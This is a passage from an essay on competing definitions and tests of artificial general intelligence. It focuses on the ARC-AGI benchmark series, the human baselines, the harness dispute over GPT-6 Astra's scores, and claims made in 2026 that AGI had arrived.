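Legg's rule sets the last number at zero, which is probably too strict. A colour-blind person fails some tasks that most people find easy, and a team given months to search could presumably find a few such tasks for almost anyone. Chen and colleagues' demand for fair comparisons is persuasive here. A fairer test would run the same search on some individual people and require the machine to do as well as they did. A pass would then mean that these searchers, with this budget, found no more gaps in the machine than in a person. That is weaker than the universal claim, and a later discovery could overturn it, but sceptics would have agreed beforehand to count it.

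### A fixed checklist

Another way to guarantee an end is to list the required abilities at the start. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Definition of AGI* because, they said, the term had become "a constantly moving goalpost". They define an AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as "a well-educated adult". Their list has ten areas, based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each area is worth 10%, and a score of 100% means AGI.

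GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and 0 for storing new long-term memories. Many of the tasks it failed are easy for people, such as recalling what a user said the day before.

Hendrycks and colleagues also separate the criterion from the test. They fix descriptions of tasks and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time, so a new dataset need not change the standard. But their checklist still relies on individual judgement for grading, and they accept that different people may give the same system different scores.

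Its main weakness is that a system could complete the list and still fail something easy that isn't on it. Legg made this complaint about fixed sets of tasks in general, and added the adversarial phase to address it. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their list is not exhaustive, that its examples are specific to English, and that other weightings would be reasonable.

The total score can also mislead. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could be generally intelligent, however well it scored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a nearly identical system, which scores 90% with no long-term memory storage, and recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total. They put the kind of reasoning that ARC-AGI tests under just one of the ten areas, so a system that failed every ARC puzzle could still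 score 90%. The checklist is also more demanding than Chollet's criterion in places, since it includes calculus, which few ordinary people find easy.

### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues use neither a list nor a search. (Leon Bergen is a different person from Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing test experiments, though both work at UC San Diego.) As Johnson explains, they look for breadth across many fields and depth within each, and do not require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike design. In place of a single test, they propose increasingly demanding levels of evidence:

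- Adequate conversation and basic literacy.
- Gold-medal performance at olympiads, and PhD-level problem solving in several fields.
- Revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make.

They hold that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that this is more than we ask of people.

Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". The word "almost" accounts for much of their disagreement with Chollet. Random sampling can support a claim about almost all tasks, while a deliberate search for failures tests a claim about all of them. A system that passed 99% of easy tasks and reliably failed the rest could satisfy Chen and colleagues but not Chollet, even if they agreed on what it could do. Aguilera Briones reached a similar result by comparing several kinds of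 definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim that current systems are AGI, while those based on psychological testing or skill acquisition did not.

The two sides also disagree about whether learning speed matters. Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level is as good a player as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but Chollet would say it shows that skill is different from intelligence, because on his definition the faster learner is more intelligent.

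Some critics think Chen and colleagues apply their definition inconsistently. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story noted that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro say that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. *Turing cycles* (2026) treats human-level intelligence as a mixed collection of abilities, so its answer to the question in the Nature title is yes in one sense and no in another.

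It is also hard to say what would count against the Nature argument. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that humans have false memories too. Each answer like this may be fair, but together they can excuse almost any failure. Chollet's criterion makes it too easy to deny AGI, and this approach has the opposite problem.

Other critics reject any inference from behaviour alone. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing at Daily Nous, returned to Ned Block's lookup-table argument against the Turing test and concluded that how a machine produces its answers is relevant evidence. The objection also applies to Chollet's criterion, because a large enough table would pass every easy task that anyone typed in.

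Vannacci (2026) goes further in *AI and the human mind*, arguing that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, and that establishing AGI would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism could not fully explain. Maudlin's point seems right, but Vannacci's standard turns the AI effect, as Rodney Brooks described it, into a rule. Hardly any machine could meet the standard, because engineers build every AI system with some mechanism, and the better they understood that mechanism, the less intelligent the system would seem.

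## What the ARC-AGI record shows about a moving target

Chollet released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019, and ARC Prize released the second and third. AI systems beat the first in about five years, the second within 15 months and the third in just over five months. The table counts a score of 85% as a pass because ARC Prize required that score for its contest's grand prize on the first two versions.

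| Version | Released | Human result | Early AI score | A clear pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 64% on average | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 60% on average | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5, June 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 42% of attempts at public games succeeded | 0.26% (frontier models, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's settings, September 2026) |

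The second version kept the coloured grids of the first but made the rules harder to find. Several rules might interact, or a rule might change with its surroundings. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025) reported the released model's result. Four months before that report, an earlier version of o3 had scored 75.7% on the first test, and ARC Prize estimated that this version would have scored about 4% on the new puzzles. This is good evidence for the defenders, because if o3 had acquired a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, it should have kept much more of its score on puzzles in the same format.

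AI systems then quickly reached high scores on the second test too. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In ARC Prize's contest for open-source programs that run offline on limited hardware, the winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry built on an open Chinese model that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard, using four modest graphics processors within a twelve-hour limit.

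ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who finished the same level. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score.

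The games in ARC-AGI-3 seem to measure something that the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 did not. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 (72.44% and 2.55%). Part of that difference may come from the software used to test them.

### How easy the tasks were for people

The early evidence that people found ARC-AGI-1 easy came from two testers, who scored 97% and 98%. In a later, larger panel, at least two people solved 98% of the puzzles they tried, but the average score was 64.2%.

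When ARC Prize launched the second version, it said the new puzzles maintained "the same relative ease for humans". People's average score of 60% roughly supports this, but the time they needed does not. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical paper on the third version, people spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they beat, and gave them one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the result as "Humans score 100%", which means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beat them all.

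ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports human results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. In 15 of the games, fewer than half of the players succeeded. Only one game would count as easy if that meant nine in ten people could beat it. Many of the failures were near misses, though. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35, but at least seven others completed six or more of its nine levels.

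In practice, "easy for humans" has meant that at least two ordinary people, out of a panel of perhaps ten, can do the task without training. ARC Prize has applied that rule to both the second and third versions, which is a point in its favour. But the rule is much looser than Chollet's phrase "easy for regular humans" suggests, and it delays when a machine counts as having caught up. When Poetiq scored 75% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the human average, the official contest was still unbeaten.

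ARC Prize changed the human standard for ARC-AGI-3 after announcing it, and the change favored AI systems. It had first compared each player with the second-best human on a level, but it switched to the median player who completed the level because a single lucky run could set an unreasonable target. It also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

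### The harness dispute

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It matters a great deal in a long game, because the model can use earlier moves only if the harness includes them in its input.

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the official harness. The harness showed the model its past moves and some brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

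OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before. OpenAI also estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

ARC Prize at first answered that a standard setup makes comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet then ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

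The Schema harness shows why he wanted that line. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves, and plan inside it. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, they reached 99% on the public games before Astra came out. They used the stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result. On Chollet's 2019 argument, some of the credit belongs to the people who devised this method. Even so, it is hard to read the early scores as proof that the models lacked the abilities the games require, since with a better method and a record of what they had tried, existing models could score nearly full marks on the public games.

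By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize was running two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter.

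Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores used different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase.

ARC Prize's 4 December results still showed a gap between harnesses. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%, so no model had yet reached 85% on it.

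ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That may be reasonable, but it is stricter than the easy-for-humans criterion, which compares machines with people. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and they would presumably have done much worse with only a notepad to rely on, so the adapter score is the fairer comparison. ARC Prize wrote that "Astra clears this bar". If it had instead used the 62.7% to insist that its test had not been beaten, the charge of goalpost-moving would have been hard to answer.

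Astra was also efficient by the test's own measure. At maximum reasoning with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish humans from AI.

Astra would still be well behind people if efficiency were measured by cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC-AGI-3 has 110 non-public games, so the run cost at least $170 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted. ARC Prize had made cost its first measure of efficiency in March 2025, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions, so here too a change in the rules made it easier for a machine to pass.

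### What ARC Prize said before and after

When ARC Prize launched the second version of its test in March 2025, it said that a system would need "a high level of adaptability and high efficiency" to beat it. Models had made large gains by the following year, when *ARC-AGI-3* gave a less flattering explanation for them. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its answers automatically and train on the successful attempts, until little in the hidden puzzles is new to it. The paper says ARC Prize believes this happened with both of the first two tests, intentionally or not.

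ARC Prize lowered the value of a pass after models had made most of the progress towards one, which is the nearest thing in the record to goalpost-moving. But it had some evidence for doing so. While solving puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt contained neither the colour code nor the name of the test. That shows the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it. The foundation also didn't withdraw all credit, since its paper describes the first two tests as having signalled the arrival of AI that can reason.

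The claims about AGI itself are harder to reconcile. In late 2025 the ARC Prize home page described ARC-AGI as a benchmark that "measures general intelligence". The foundation says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that scoring near the maximum on the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Both statements can be true, because a test can measure general intelligence only up to a level short of AGI. But someone who read the home page, or just the name "ARC-AGI", could reasonably have expected a full score to mean more.

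ARC Prize was less cautious about low scores. It introduced its human data for ARC-AGI-3 by saying, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." After Astra beat the human baseline, the foundation gave other reasons for doubt: the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the open-endedness of the real world. The games had the same limits in March. These doubts were consistent with ARC Prize's earlier statement that a pass would not prove AGI, but the foundation had lost its main evidence that AGI had not been reached. If the adapter score counts, none of the three tests now contains a substantial set of tasks that people can do and the best systems cannot.

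The foundation's wording changed accordingly. ARC Prize (2025) stated that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". Its September 2026 post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, says of Astra only that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", which is much weaker than denying that Astra is AGI.

*ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. This concedes less to the charge of goalpost-moving than it seems to, because the gap between fixed human abilities and improving machines will change even if the standard stays the same. The charge would hold only if the human side of the comparison changed as well.

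### Others declared AGI in September 2026

Some people didn't wait for another test before claiming AGI. After Astra's release, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Without these, nobody can check their claims or tell whether they later retreat from them.

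The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, checked Astra against the tests researchers have proposed for AGI and found evidence on only some of them. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. If ordinary people can easily do some of the computer tasks Astra failed, those tasks are enough to show that it does not meet Chollet's criterion, and ARC Prize does not need to supply others.

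The Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model had found the proof and Astra had only helped verify it.

The consultancy Forrester did define AGI in advance. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* announced the first of four stages that it had forecast for some time between 2026 and 2030. A system at this stage works "within a specific domain under close supervision", a standard so low that it leaves out the generality in "artificial general intelligence". Forrester also cited a pass on ARC-AGI-3 as a sign of AGI, although the test's makers had said that a pass would not be proof.

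### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. In its September post, the foundation said it was exploring how to evaluate "recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation".

Whether this fits the easy-for-humans criterion depends on the tasks. Ordinary people invent things all the time. A child makes up a game with whatever is in the room, and an adult without a screwdriver tries a coin. A test of problems like these could be easy for most people and would extend the series naturally.

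The foundation seems to have something more demanding in mind. In arguing that current models fall short of AGI, *ARC-AGI-3* mentions that they cannot produce "paradigm-shifting innovation", but hardly any humans produce that either. Faisal reports that AI was credited in the December results with being able to work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has formalised them, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis given as an example. If the remaining gap is finding the right way to formalise an unsolved problem, then AI is being compared with a small number of exceptional scientists.

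Such a test could still fit the definition of AGI that ARC Prize used in 2026, the ability "to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", because that includes the skills of great inventors. It could not fit Chollet's December 2024 sentence about regular humans. A low score would show that AI lacks a rare human ability, and a critic could fairly say that ARC Prize had raised the standard after machines reached the old one.

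Human testing should show whether ARC-AGI-4 keeps the easy-for-humans criterion. In its post on human performance, ARC Prize promised that future benchmarks would stay grounded in what people can do. Neither its September post nor Faisal's account of the December results mentions a human panel for ARC-AGI-4. If ARC Prize again recruits members of the public, and at least two people in a small group solve each task without training, it will have kept the rule it applied to the last two versions, but if it needs inventors or scientists to show that the tasks can be solved, it will have adopted a new criterion.
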